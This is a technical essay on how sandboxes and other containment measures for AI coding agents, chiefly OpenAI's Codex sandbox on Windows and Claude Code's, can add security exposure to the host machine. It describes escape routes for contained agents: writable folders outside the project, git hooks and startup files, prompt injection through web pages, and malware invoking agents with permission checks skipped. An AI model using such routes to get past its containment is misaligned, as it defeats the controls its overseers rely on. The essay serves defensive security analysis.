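# When AI containment measures weaken the security of the surrounding system

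## What containment adds to a computer, and who else can use it

AI containment measures are the programs, accounts, permissions and rules that people add to a computer to limit what an AI agent can read, change, run or reach. The most common is the sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent's commands run while the operating system or a virtual machine enforces the limits. Developers want these limits because agents now work on ordinary laptops, next to passwords, private files and company source code. But installing them also changes the computer for every other user and program on it. Some of these can use a new account, a background service or a loosened system setting for their own purposes.

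### How an agent comes by its permissions

A coding agent is a language model joined to a program, called the harness, that can act on a computer. The model usually runs in the cloud. The harness runs on the user's machine, where it carries out the model's requests, such as running a test or editing a file, and returns the results. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way. A desktop agent uses the graphical interface instead. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes one, Copilot Actions, which clicks, types and scrolls in the user's applications.

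By default, a coding agent has all of its user's access. Operating systems attach permissions to a principal, which is normally a user account on a personal computer. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a founding paper of computer security published by Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations. The access control list (ACL) on a file names the accounts that may read or write it, and the system checks which account a program runs under, regardless of who wrote the program. A harness that a developer starts can therefore do whatever the developer can. *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, an account by the OpenAI engineer Wiesen, says this of Codex. A practical reason to leave this access in place is that the work is open-ended, so nobody can say beforehand which shells, package managers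 and build tools a task will need.

A sandbox limits this inheritance. The operating system runs each of the agent's commands with reduced rights, and the same limits apply to every process the command starts. In Codex's default mode, the agent can read almost anywhere, write only in the folder where the user started it, and use the internet only if the user allows it. OpenAI's *Sandbox* also describes a stricter read-only mode and a full-access mode with no limits. Approval prompts are a separate control that lets a person allow or refuse a step that would exceed the sandbox's limits.

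Sandbox coverage varies by product. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and then covers only shell commands. The built-in file tools follow permission rules instead, while local helper servers and hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically) keep the user's full access. If a required package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. An informal survey of 68 coding-agent users in *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) found that 26 (38.2%) ran a sandbox and 35 had never used one. About a third of the respondents worked in security, so the share of all developers who use a sandbox is probably lower.

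Enforcing the limits requires adding software, accounts and security settings to the machine. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox relies on bubblewrap, which builds the restricted environment, and socat, which relays traffic to a proxy, a program that makes network connections for other programs and can filter them. Recent Ubuntu versions also need an extra security profile. Microsoft's feature creates a separate account for each agent and gives it access to folders. OpenAI's Codex sandbox for Windows adds two local accounts, firewall rules, access control list (ACL) entries and stored passwords.

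### The other actors

Five kinds of actor other than the agent may come across these additions. They start with different capabilities, which determine what counts as a gain for them.

A second user may be a colleague on a shared server, or an account under which a service runs. Normally that user cannot open the first user's private files. *CVE-2026-46406* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, records a failure of this separation in Claude Code. From version 2.1.59 until a fix in 2.1.128, the command for copying a response left the text in a temporary file that any local user could read. If a privileged user had run the command, the text might have included passwords or keys. The command is not part of containment, but the flaw shows that a second user can be a practical risk.

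Malware that runs as the user can already access everything the user can, so a containment measure gives it more access only by opening a way to administrator rights or another person's data. Such malware can also use the agent itself, and the agent's permission checks won't stop it if whoever runs the agent can turn them off. In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of nx, a JavaScript build tool. The code collected credentials and, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025), posted them to GitHub under the victims' own accounts. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it also prompted AI command-line tools already on the machine to search for files, using the flags that skip their permission checks.

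Some processes, at the other extreme, have almost no rights. Windows gives each process a trust label called an integrity level, and a process normally cannot write to anything with a higher label than its own. In the Chromium browser, the renderer, which draws web pages, runs at the untrusted level. It is so restricted that the main browser process must open almost every resource for it. Browser makers accept this inconvenience because hostile pages sometimes take over the renderer. If a containment measure leaves a file or local service open to low-trust processes, an attacker confined to the renderer gains significant new access.

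A host on the local network, such as another laptop on the same Wi-Fi, has no account on the machine and can reach only the programs that accept outside connections. Helpers meant for local use should listen on loopback, the network address that programs on the same machine use to connect to each other. One wrong setting can expose such a helper to every host on the local network.

The last case is a supplier whose software an attacker has altered before it arrives. This happened to the makers of nx and, in March 2026, to the makers of LiteLLM, a gateway through which organizations send requests to AI models. Two malicious LiteLLM releases may have exposed credentials of more than 2,500 organizations, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026). heise online's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* reported that the attackers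 had obtained the maintainer's credentials through an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's build process.

Two recent sandbox designs leave most of these actors aside. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux sandbox, assumes that its supervising program is trustworthy, and excludes privileged local attackers. Prasakis treats the agent as the adversary and assumes that threats run only from the sandbox to the host. These assumptions are fair for papers about confining agents, but they leave open what the confinement offers to anyone else. Microsoft comes closer to this question with a design principle that nobody except an agent's owner, not even an administrator, should have special access to the agent.

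### Escape and added exposure

In an escape, the agent itself gets past its restrictions. Codex versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 had a flaw that made this possible. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), the sandbox could accept the model's choice of writable folder, even if that folder lay outside the one where the user had started the session. The agent could then write files and run commands wherever the Codex process had permission. CIRCL's *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (2025) notes that the block on network access still held. In version 0.39.0, OpenAI tied the boundary to the user's starting folder.

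Added exposure is access that another actor gains, or could gain through a defect, because someone installed a containment measure. For example, Claude Desktop for Windows includes CoworkVMService, a background service that creates files for a virtual machine. MITRE's *CVE-2026-44470* (2026) records that, before version 1.3834.0, a local user without administrator rights could exploit this service to gain higher privileges.

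At worst, the Codex flaw left the machine roughly as secure as it would have been with no sandbox, though its owner wrongly believed it was protected. The service flaw left the machine less secure than it would have been without the service, however well the agent behaved. A single defect could also do both kinds of harm, because a contained agent that reached a flawed privileged service might escape with more rights than its user had.

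### Comparing the machine before and after

Benefit and added exposure both come out of one comparison. List every possible triple of actor, operation and object before installation, that is, who can do what to which thing. Then list them again for the machine afterwards. What the agent has lost is the benefit, and what any other actor has gained is the added exposure. With *B* for the set of triples before, *A* for the set after and *g* for the agent:

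- benefit = all triples (*g*, operation, object) that are in *B* and not in *A*
- added exposure = all triples (*a*, operation, object) with *a* ≠ *g* that are in *A* and not in *B*

Suppose a developer shares a Linux workstation with a colleague and installs a sandbox that confines an AI agent to the project folder. The agent sends its requests to a model provider through a proxy on loopback. The proxy runs under the developer's account and adds the developer's API key to the requests, so the agent never receives the key. The proxy accepts connections from any program on the machine.

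| Actor | Operation | Object | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | read | developer's login keys | yes | no |
| Agent | write | developer's files outside the project | yes | no |
| Agent | read | API key | yes | no |
| Agent | send requests with | API key | yes | yes |
| Colleague | read | API key | no | no |
| Colleague | send requests with | API key | no | yes |
| Malware running as the developer | read | API key | yes | yes |
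| Host on the local network | send requests with | API key | no | no |

The agent has lost three abilities, while the colleague has gained one that an audit would miss if it checked only who can *read* the key. Malware running under the developer's account can do no more than before, because it could already read the key. The last row holds only while the proxy listens solely on loopback.

"Before" has to mean the same machine with the same agent running uncontained. Otherwise the comparison would count exposure that the agent introduced as an effect of the sandbox. With this baseline, Claude Code's readable temporary file would appear in both lists and cancel out. An outsider who steers the agent through instructions hidden in a web page doesn't need a separate row for what he does through the agent, because he can do only what the agent can.

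The list needs a separate column for access that someone gains only if a component fails, because a privileged service that works correctly may give nobody any new access. It must also include access gained through a chain of steps. Anthropic warns that when a user turns off the sandbox's file limits, a sandboxed command can widen its own access by writing shell startup files or programs that later commands run. A process that can write a file someone else will execute eventually gains that person's permissions. In practice nobody can list every file, so an auditor has to group objects into classes such as "files only this user can read". The number of rows is a poor measure of risk, since one row that leads to administrator rights matters more than dozens that lead to a scratch folder.

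### Four sources of added exposure

Some containment measures add exposure because their design grants access. Microsoft's agent accounts can get read and write access to six folders in the user's profile, including Documents and Downloads, though newer preview builds ask for consent first. Any other program that runs under such an account can use whatever access the user has granted that account. Only an administrator can turn the feature on, but it then applies to every user of the device. OpenAI rejected one design for Windows because a label that let the agent write to a project would have let every low-integrity process write there too. There is no bug to patch in such cases, so the maker has to change the design or accept the exposure.

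New privileged code, by contrast, does harm only if it has a defect, and how much depends on the rights it runs with. Sandlock, about 7,000 lines of code in all, needs no administrator rights, so a defect in its supervisor should allow nothing the user couldn't already do. A defect in a service with system privileges can compromise the whole machine.

Sometimes a containment measure requires switching off a protection. Bubblewrap depends on user namespaces, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary user hold administrator-like rights inside an isolated view of the system. Recent versions of Ubuntu restrict this feature, so Anthropic and OpenAI both point users to a profile that makes an exception for bubblewrap. If that fails, OpenAI's documented fallback is to disable the restriction for the entire machine, which lets every program on it, including malware, use the feature again.

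The remaining source is secrets gathered in one place. SideKernel, Prasakis's macOS sandbox, keeps the agent's login outside the sandbox. A proxy on the host adds the credentials to outgoing requests. This protects the credentials from the agent but also makes the proxy worth attacking. A breach can do more damage when the proxy holds more keys, and a gateway that serves a whole organization may hold the keys to all its model providers.

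### The confused deputy and economy of mechanism

Two old ideas from computer security explain why protective software is prone to these problems. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) illustrates one with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The staff gave a compiler permission to write to files in its home directory so that it could record statistics there. Users could also choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let the output overwrite the billing records.

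A program is a confused deputy when a caller with less authority causes it to use its greater authority on the caller's behalf. The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its license, and could not keep them apart. Hardy stresses that the code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written. It became wrong when somebody gave the compiler a new privilege, though the code had not changed. Checking for the name of the billing file would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and might hold more later. Hardy's remedy was the capability, which both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write to it.

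Containment software easily ends up in the same position as the compiler, because it often needs authority that the agent lacks, and it accepts file paths and requests from callers with fewer rights. For example, CoworkVMService used system privileges to create files in a folder that an ordinary user could replace. In the invented example, anyone who connects to the proxy can spend the developer's money.

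Hardy also noticed that Tymshare's rule for when a program could open a file had grown to fourteen logical operators. Each new permission made some secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke a legitimate one. Saltzer and Schroeder had already stated the principle of economy of mechanism, which is to keep the design of a protection system as simple and small as possible. The principle is good advice for any software, but they gave a reason specific to security. Errors that open an improper access path don't show up in normal use, because normal users don't try improper paths. Someone has to find these errors by inspection, line by line if necessary, which is feasible only if the system is small and simple.

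Users will complain within the hour if a sandbox stops the agent from running tests, but nobody complains if it also lets a second user write to the project folder, because nothing breaks. Economy of mechanism still doesn't justify leaving agents uncontained, since a mechanism can be too simple to work. Wiesen admits that the Codex sandbox for Windows is "not a particularly simple system", but a simpler prototype had imposed network limits that any program could ignore.

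## File permissions and integrity labels

On Windows, the Codex sandbox limits where an agent can write by changing the permissions on the developer's files. Whether this change also gives anyone else access depends on how Windows checks if a program may write to a file.

### How Windows decides on a write

Every running program has a token, a record that Windows keeps of the program's identity and rights. Windows identifies principals by security identifiers (SIDs), and the token contains SIDs for the user, the user's groups, and the current login session. The Everyone group, which covers practically all users, also has a SID. According to Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design*, Windows compares these SIDs with the file's ACL, and the token also holds the program's integrity level.

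Windows checks a file's integrity level before its ACL. Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control* lists four levels: low, medium, high and system. An ordinary user's programs run at medium, and a file without a label also counts as medium. A program can't write to a file with a higher level than its own, even if the ACL would allow it, but by default the integrity check doesn't stop it from reading the file.

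If the levels permit the write, Windows checks the ACL. Each entry allows or denies certain kinds of access to one SID. The write goes ahead if an entry allows it to a SID in the token and no earlier entry denies it. Deny entries normally come first.

A program can make a restricted copy of its token that carries a list of restricting SIDs. According to Microsoft's *CreateRestrictedToken function (securitybaseapi.h)*, Windows then checks the ACL twice, once with the ordinary SIDs and once with the restricting ones, and allows access only if both checks succeed. With a write-restricted token, the second check applies only to writes, so the program can still read whatever it could read before.

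With *E* for the ordinary SIDs in a write-restricted token and *R* for the restricting SIDs, a program can write to a file only if:

- level(program) ≥ level(file)
- the ACL allows the write to *E*
- the ACL allows the write to *R*

A program with an ordinary token has to meet only the first two conditions, though administrators and backup programs can have privileges that bypass the ACL. A sandbox designer can therefore give an agent access to a folder by lowering the folder's integrity level, adding an ACL entry for an identity that the agent already has, or adding one for a SID that appears only in *R*.

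### Why OpenAI rejected integrity labels

In his 2026 account of the Codex sandbox, Wiesen recalls that a design using integrity labels "looked elegant on paper". Codex would run at low integrity, its setup program would relabel the project folder as low, and Windows would block the agent from writing almost anywhere else. Nobody would need administrator rights to install it.

An integrity label specifies a level of trust, so it cannot single out one program. The ACL would still apply, but it admits every low-integrity process that runs under the developer's account. Wiesen objects that relabelling the developer's real working copy would turn it into a "low-integrity sink" for the whole machine.

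Programs often run at low integrity because their makers expect attackers to take them over, for example through a malicious document. Normally, an attacker who controls such a program can't change the developer's source code. After the relabelling, the attacker could alter a build script, which the developer would later run at medium integrity, with an ordinary user's full access.

Windows starts a new process at the user's integrity level or the program file's, whichever is lower. This rule would reduce the danger slightly, because a compiled program with a low label would run at low integrity even if the developer started it. But when the developer runs a script, it usually runs in an interpreter installed elsewhere, which would still start at medium. The rule would also be a nuisance, because programs the developer had just built in the folder could start at low integrity and fail to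 save their files.

Chromium's renderer would still be unable to write to a file labeled low, because it runs at the untrusted level, which is below low. The label benefits only processes whose level is at least low but below that of ordinary files.

Wiesen also considered Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine that would have left the permissions on the developer's files unchanged. He rejected it because Codex has to work directly with the developer's files and tools, and because the Home edition of Windows doesn't include it.

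### A SID that belongs to nobody

OpenAI's first working prototype used a synthetic SID, which corresponds to no account or group but can still appear in an ACL. The setup program created a SID called sandbox-write and gave it permission to write, execute and delete in the folder where the user had started Codex and in any other folder the user had configured as writable. Codex then ran the agent's commands under the developer's account with a write-restricted token. The token's restricting list contained sandbox-write, the login session's SID and Everyone.

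Suppose the agent tries to edit a source file in the project. The first ACL check succeeds because the developer may edit the file, and the second succeeds because an entry gives the sandbox-write SID write access. If the agent tries to edit a letter in the Documents folder, the first check succeeds again but the second fails, because no entry there names a restricting SID.

The entry for sandbox-write gives other programs no new access. Codex puts this SID only in the restricting list, which can only take access away. Malware running as the developer could create a token with the same restricting SID, but that token would give it less access than it already had.

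Inside the writable project, Codex denies the synthetic SID write access to the .git, .codex and .agents folders. The .git folder contains the project's history and its hooks, which are commands that Git runs automatically. If the agent could change a hook, code it wrote might run outside the sandbox the next time the developer saved a version of the project.

Codex gained these exceptions over several months. According to OpenAI engineers' notes on their code changes, it began protecting .git in November 2025. An outside contributor extended that protection in January 2026 to projects where .git is a file, as it is in some Git setups, and protection for .agents followed in February. Codex had also kept its list of synthetic SIDs in a file inside the project, where the agent could overwrite it, until OpenAI moved the file in November 2025.

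Claude Code's list is more selective. Anthropic blocks writes to the hooks and configuration inside .git but leaves the rest writable, so that the agent can still record its changes. The sandbox also protects shell startup files, editor settings and the files from which Claude Code loads its own configuration. Users cannot exempt any of these by adding a write rule without also turning off the sandbox's file limits.

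No such list can cover everything the developer will later run, because build scripts and tests have to stay writable for the agent to do its job. Anyone who can write to a project folder may therefore eventually be able to run code as the developer, so it is important to know exactly who has write access.

### One project folder under four designs

Take a project folder on a shared Windows computer. It has no integrity label, and besides administrators and the system, its ACL lets only the developer write. Four designs would each let a contained agent write there:

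- **Low label:** the agent runs as the developer at low integrity, and the folder has a low label.
- **Everyone:** the agent runs as the developer with a write-restricted token whose only restricting SID is Everyone, and the ACL lets Everyone write.
- **Sandbox account:** the agent runs under a separate account, and the ACL lets that account write.
- **Synthetic SID:** the agent runs as the developer with a write-restricted token, and the ACL lets a synthetic SID write.

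| Who can write to the folder? | No sandbox | Low label | Everyone | Sandbox account | Synthetic SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Malware running as the developer at medium integrity | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Low-integrity program running as the developer | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Second user of the computer | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Another program running under the sandbox account | – | – | – | yes | – |
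| Agent working on another of the developer's projects | yes | yes | yes | yes | only if both projects use the same SID |

Setting a folder's integrity label to low lets the user's low-integrity programs write to it, but the ACL still excludes other users. Granting Everyone write access lets those users in, but low-integrity programs remain blocked because the folder's label is still medium. Granting access to a sandbox account exposes the folder only to programs running under that account, and granting it to a synthetic SID gives no access to anything outside the sandbox.

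The last row shows a limit on the sandbox's benefit, since an uncontained agent could have written to every project anyway. Until February 2026, Codex used a single SID for all projects, so an agent working on one could also write to others that Codex had already opened. OpenAI then gave each project its own SID, but temporary folders and additional writable folders still shared one.

### Folders that Everyone can already write to

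OpenAI had to include Everyone in the restricting list, which left a gap even in read-only mode. An agent's command passes the second check in any folder where Everyone may write, even one unrelated to the project. In an early description of the feature, OpenAI's *Sandboxing* acknowledged that the sandbox could not prevent the agent from creating, changing or deleting files in such folders.

In November 2025 OpenAI added a warning that listed some of these folders. Two weeks later Codex began adding entries that deny the synthetic SID write access to them. Windows checks these entries before the one that grants Everyone access, so the agent's command fails. But Codex has to find the folders before it can protect them. Earlier that month OpenAI had limited the scan to two seconds and made it skip some directories, so it could miss folders on a large disk. OpenAI's *Windows*, the current user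 guide, still warns that the sandbox can't fully protect folders with such broad permissions, and advises users to remove Everyone's write access where appropriate.

The sandbox does not protect folders that every user of the machine can write to, but it adds no exposure, because users already had this access. If the owner removes that permission, as advised, other users lose write access too, which better protects the machine against both people and the agent. However, some shared programs may depend on the old permission and stop working.

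### Read access for the sandbox accounts

The prototype's network limits were weak, and Windows Firewall could not apply a rule to a synthetic SID. To replace those limits, OpenAI moved the agent's commands to two local accounts and used the firewall to block internet access for one of them. It kept the write-restricted token and the synthetic SID.

The move changed the first ACL check, which now tests whether the sandbox account may open a file. By default, one user can't read another user's profile, the folder that holds their documents and settings. OpenAI wanted Codex to be able to read almost everything the developer could, so the setup program began giving the sandbox accounts read access to the developer's profile and several system folders. The accounts also need write access to the project, because an entry for the synthetic SID satisfies only the second check. Since January 2026,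 ACL entries have named a group that contains the sandbox accounts instead of each account.

The effect of these grants depends on who could already read the folder. Ordinary users can already read most of Windows and Program Files, so grants there give the sandbox accounts little new access. The same is true of ProgramData, where applications keep data for all users, though some applications restrict their own subfolders. But only the developer, administrators and the system could previously read the developer's profile. Now any program running under a sandbox account can read the parts that the setup program has opened, as can any account later added to the group.

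Write access to the project extends just as far. The agent's own commands must also pass the check against the synthetic SID, but another program running under the same account with an ordinary token would not. The table lists this access in the "sandbox account" column. If two people's sandboxes on a shared computer use the same account, each person's agent may be able to read files that the other person's setup has made accessible, so an administrator should check for this.

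In February 2026, users on GitHub, where OpenAI publishes the Codex code, complained about the read grants. According to Gadget Hacks' *OpenAI Codex Windows Sandbox*, the sandbox accounts had received access to the whole C:\Users folder, which contains all user profiles, and in some cases to entire secondary drives. SSH, a program for logging in to other computers, stopped working for some users because it rejects private keys that other accounts can read, and the grants had made their keys readable to the sandbox accounts. One user also traced failures in the Vivaldi browser and in Cricut Design Space, a design program, to the new ACL entries. Reinstalling the programs didn't help, but removing the entries did.

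OpenAI replied that broad read access was unlikely to change soon, and that users who objected could switch to the weaker mode, which did not use separate accounts. But on February 26, OpenAI's *don't grant sandbox read access to ~/.ssh and a few other dirs* excluded ten folders in the profile from the read grants, including those where SSH, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud tools and the encryption program GnuPG keep credentials. The stated reason was that SSH reported a problem. If the setup program could not list the contents of the profile, it granted read access to the whole profile.

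According to OpenAI's *windows-sandbox-rs*, engineers stopped adding entries to the top-level profile folder in April. They also made the setup program read the user's SSH configuration and skip any profile folder the configuration mentions, since people sometimes keep keys in unusual places. These two changes show that OpenAI had narrowed read access, although Gadget Hacks reported in May that nobody had confirmed this.

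Even so, a list of exclusions protects only the files someone thought to exclude. OpenAI's own test for the February change treats the Documents folder as readable, and many people keep contracts and tax records there. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer beta feature that reverses the approach. Users can list the folders an agent may read and block access to particular files inside them, including on Windows.

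### Is the footprint small?

Wiesen concedes that the prototype left real ACL entries on the developer's machine. He calls them "not particularly invasive" because each applies to a synthetic SID that only the sandbox uses.

He is right about who gains access in the prototype, because a SID used only to restrict tokens cannot give another program more access. A low-integrity label would have required the developer to trust every low-integrity program on the machine.

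The synthetic SID's small footprint doesn't show that the current design's whole footprint is small, because the design also needs entries for real accounts. Windows accepts those accounts in the first check, for both reading and writing, so the entries create new access. Separate accounts may still be justified, because they give Codex a firewall rule that the agent's programs cannot simply ignore.

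Wiesen's defence also considers only access. Even without an attack, the sandbox damaged people's machines so that their SSH keys and browsers stopped working. Some of those people might respond by turning the sandbox off.

### Permissions that stay behind

An ACL entry is stored on disk with the file or folder, so it remains after the agent's session ends. On macOS, Codex instead generates a set of rules for the system's sandbox and can change them without touching the files. Wiesen lists the difficulty of changing ACLs later as one drawback of the Windows design. In January 2026 OpenAI had to rerun the setup program on users' machines, partly because the permissions no longer matched the intended ones.

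An ACL cannot contain a pattern such as "all files ending in .env". When a user denies the agent access to such files, Codex has to find the existing ones before it starts a command and add a deny entry to each, according to OpenAI's notes on the feature. A matching file that appears while the command is running gets no entry. The deny entries persist on disk, and Codex's cleanup removes only those that belong to the same sandbox account.

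Uninstalling the product may not remove the entries either. Users in the February discussion found entries for Codex's accounts throughout their file systems after they had uninstalled it. If the accounts still exist, anyone who can run a program under one of them has the access its entries grant. If the accounts no longer exist, the entries grant no access, because Windows does not give an old SID to a new account.

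Permission entries may still cause trouble after Windows can no longer match their SIDs to any account. In *Gemini in Sandbox Fails to Run or Acess env Variables*, on Google's developer forum, a user of the company's coding program Antigravity reported that such entries kept building up. The agent's terminal then stopped working, and eventually the chat program Discord did too. The user wrote a script to remove the entries, after which everything worked until they built up again. Another user reported a similar terminal failure that ended after a cleanup and a reinstallation. These are users' own diagnoses, and the reinstallation may have fixed something else.

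On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox stops the agent from creating a protected settings file by putting an empty read-only file in its place while a command runs. If something kills the session before the sandbox removes the empty file, later attempts to save a setting there fail, though nobody gains access this way. Since version 2.1.257, Claude Code's diagnostic command has warned about leftover files, but the user has to delete them.

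On Windows, a new file normally belongs to the account running the program that created it, and the owner can usually change the file's ACL. Files that an agent creates under a sandbox account may therefore still belong to that account long after the task is finished. An administrator who wants to undo all the ownership and permission changes needs to know what the permissions were before installation, which is a reason to record them first.

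### Relabelling shared folders on Linux

SELinux, which Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux turn on by default, is a Linux counterpart to integrity labels. It gives every process and file a label and allows only the access that its policy permits for those labels. It can only further restrict the access that ordinary file permissions allow.

The labels become a problem when a developer runs an agent in a container, an isolated group of processes with its own view of the file system. The developer can mount a project folder from the host inside the container, but SELinux normally stops a container from using files with the label of a user's home folder, so someone has to relabel the project first.

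Docker and Podman, two widely used programs for running containers, can do this when they mount the folder. According to their official documentation, the option z gives the files a label that all containers share, and the option Z gives them a label that only one container can use. For the private label, SELinux normally assigns the container a pair of category numbers, and Docker or Podman writes the same pair on the files.

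The shared label resembles Windows's low label, since it opens the folder to a whole class of processes. The exposure is smaller, because another container normally can't see a folder that isn't mounted inside it. But if an attacker breaks out of a different container on the same host, SELinux will no longer block access to the project, though ordinary file permissions still may. The private label keeps the SELinux barrier in place, much as OpenAI's separate SID for each project keeps a barrier on Windows.

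Both options change the labels on the host's real files. Docker's documentation warns that this can have effects outside Docker, and that applying the Z option to a system directory such as /home or /usr can make the host unusable. The new labels remain after the container is removed, until someone restores the old ones.

### Folders from which other people run programs

Write access to some files and folders is risky even if only the agent receives it. Anthropic warns against letting an agent write to folders on the command search path, system configuration folders or shell startup files, because other users or system processes may later run or load what the agent puts there.

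Suppose a team keeps its scripts in a shared folder on a Linux server that every member can write to. A developer's installation command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, so the developer adds the folder to the list of writable paths. Hidden instructions in a web page then lead the agent to alter one of the scripts. When a colleague runs the altered script, the attacker's code can read the colleague's private files.

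In this example the sandbox gave the agent no permission that the developer lacked. Claude Code's write list only relaxes the sandbox's own limits, so an agent running without the sandbox could have altered the script too. But the sandbox may have removed a different safeguard, the request for the user's approval. In its auto-allow mode, Claude Code runs most sandboxed commands without asking the user, even where it would normally ask before editing a file. A developer who uses this mode and widens the write list may never see the request that would have revealed the change.

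On Windows, a sandbox with its own account can make the mistake worse. If an administrator gives that account write access to a shared tools folder, other programs under the account can use the new ACL permission too, and it may last longer than the project that needed it. By contrast, OpenAI set permissions in March 2026 that let its sandbox accounts read and execute the small program that starts the agent's commands, but not modify it.

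## Administrator-level installers, accounts and policy files

Codex doesn't need an administrator's help to limit where an agent can write, because it uses a synthetic security identifier (SID). Limiting the agent's network access is harder because Windows generally lets only administrators change the firewall. OpenAI therefore gave up its original aim of a sandbox that any user could install.

### Why the firewall needed new accounts

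The prototype restricted the agent's internet access by changing settings that developers' tools read. It pointed the tools to a proxy address where nothing was listening and made Git's remote connections fail. This stopped many ordinary tools, but not a program that opened its own connection.

Windows Firewall can block such a program, but Wiesen found no rule that would match only the agent's commands. The commands ran under the developer's account, so a rule for that account would also have blocked the developer's own traffic. A rule for Codex's own program file would not have covered the Git and Python processes that the agent starts, while a rule for Python would have blocked all of the developer's Python programs. The agent's commands were distinguishable only by the synthetic SID in their restricted tokens, and a firewall rule cannot refer to that SID.

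OpenAI therefore moved the commands to the two sandbox accounts. The setup program creates these accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline, and adds firewall rules that block all outgoing connections from the offline account. This requires administrator rights, so Windows asks for approval through a User Account Control (UAC) prompt. After setup, Codex itself runs with the developer's ordinary rights. In February 2026 OpenAI began presenting this "elevated" sandbox as the default, and it keeps the prototype as a fallback for people who cannot get an administrator's approval.

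### What the setup leaves behind

The two accounts let the firewall distinguish the agent's programs from the developer's. Other programs could also run under these accounts, with the read access the setup program granted to each. A second user of the machine who could start a program under either account would gain a great deal, but malware running as the developer would gain little.

Codex needs a sandbox account's password to log in each time it runs a command. The setup program encrypts both accounts' passwords with the Data Protection API (DPAPI), a Windows feature for protecting secrets, and stores them on disk where the sandbox accounts can't read them. If they could, a command without network access might obtain the online account's password and use it to start a program with network access, which would be an escape.

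The risk from other users depends on whether the software uses Windows' DPAPI to tie the encryption to one user or to the whole machine. With the machine-wide option, any program on the machine that can read the encrypted file can also decrypt it, so only the folder's permissions keep other users out. An auditor should check both the option and the permissions. Copying the secrets also creates a risk, and OpenAI tells users to leave out the folder that holds Codex's secrets when they send in diagnostic logs.

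Storing passwords may be safer than the obvious alternative, a background service with system privileges that keeps running after setup and starts commands under other accounts. Control of such a service would be far more useful to an attacker than the password of an account with few rights.

The firewall rules add the least risk. A rule that blocks connections only removes access, so a mistake in it could restore the agent's network access but would not give anyone else access. The agent cannot remove the rules, because that takes administrator rights. When the setup program runs, it checks that any existing rules are correct. A rule that let other computers connect to the machine would be more dangerous, but Wiesen's list of setup steps includes none.

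The last addition is a small program, the command runner, that starts the agent's commands. Codex runs under the developer's account, and Windows would not let it reliably start a program with a restricted token that belonged to another user. So Codex starts the runner under the sandbox account with an ordinary token, and the runner then makes a restricted token and uses it to start the agent's command. This protects the machine by keeping the write limits in force after the change of user.

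The runner and Codex belong to different users, so they need a channel to pass commands and output. According to *windows-sandbox*, OpenAI's note on a change to this code, the other sandboxes don't need a second control process like this.

Cymulate's *OpenAI Codex CLI Named Pipe Vulnerability* describes how this channel accepted connections from every account on the machine. On a shared Windows computer, another ordinary user could take over the channel when a developer ran a command in Codex, then give the agent false output and steal the developer's OpenAI credentials, some of which stayed valid after the session. Cymulate, which sells security testing, reported the flaw in February 2026. OpenAI fixed it on April 24 by restricting the channel to the sandbox account and checking that the program at the other end is the runner Codex started.

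Cymulate rated the flaw 8.5 out of 10 on version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), although the factor ratings it lists produce a score of 8.2. Both scores count as high. The sandbox clearly added exposure, since the channel exists only because the commands run under a separate account. Developers who had installed the stronger sandbox were open to an attack from colleagues that an uncontained agent would not have allowed.

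### A separate program for setup

OpenAI put the administrator-level work into a separate program for several reasons, according to Wiesen. Codex needs to ask for administrator rights only when it starts this program, and the harness can run without them. The program can finish long setup tasks even if the user closes Codex. The split also keeps Windows-only code out of Codex on other systems and puts the different kinds of setup in one place.

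Running the harness without administrator rights improves security considerably, because it handles text from the model, web pages and whatever files the agent opens, and a defect in it would be much worse if it had those rights. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised keeping privileged programs small, which makes them easier to inspect.

But the setup program gets the list of folders to open to the sandbox accounts from Codex, so it is in a similar position to Hardy's compiler. If it failed to check a folder properly, malware running as the developer might cause it to change permissions on someone else's files. An attacker who altered the setup program before it reached the user would also gain control of the whole machine once the user approved the prompt, whereas a tampered coding tool normally gets only the access of the person who runs it.

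Most public reports of trouble with this program are about it failing to start. Codex runs it again from time to time, with ordinary rights, to refresh the sandbox's permissions. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI removed some data embedded in the program file. Two days later, someone reported that Windows now treated the program as an installer and required administrator rights. OpenAI restored the missing declaration on June 3. A user without administrator rights described the same problem in a post about error 740 on OpenAI's user forum. No sandboxed command would start on that machine, and the fallback sandbox also failed.

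*Codex Desktop for Windows*, another post on that forum, describes a different failure on August 6. Windows refused to run the setup program from the Microsoft Store version's folder, although an identical copy in another folder worked. Codex itself wrote the report for the user and found no privilege escalation, escape or unauthorized access. The agent's commands did not start, and Codex did not run them without limits instead. Later that month, another user reported in *Codex Windows sandbox setup refresh fails; Computer Use and Node REPL unusable* that a failed refresh had also disabled the feature that lets Codex operate other applications.

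The August 6 report came from an attempt to repair one machine, not from a search for weaknesses in the setup program. It is good evidence that this failure did not harm security, but it is little help in judging whether the program has exploitable defects. After the user worked around the problem, the program still could not change the permissions on a folder that belonged to an administrator. This is mildly reassuring because it is consistent with the refresh running with ordinary rights, which would limit the damage a defect could do at that stage.

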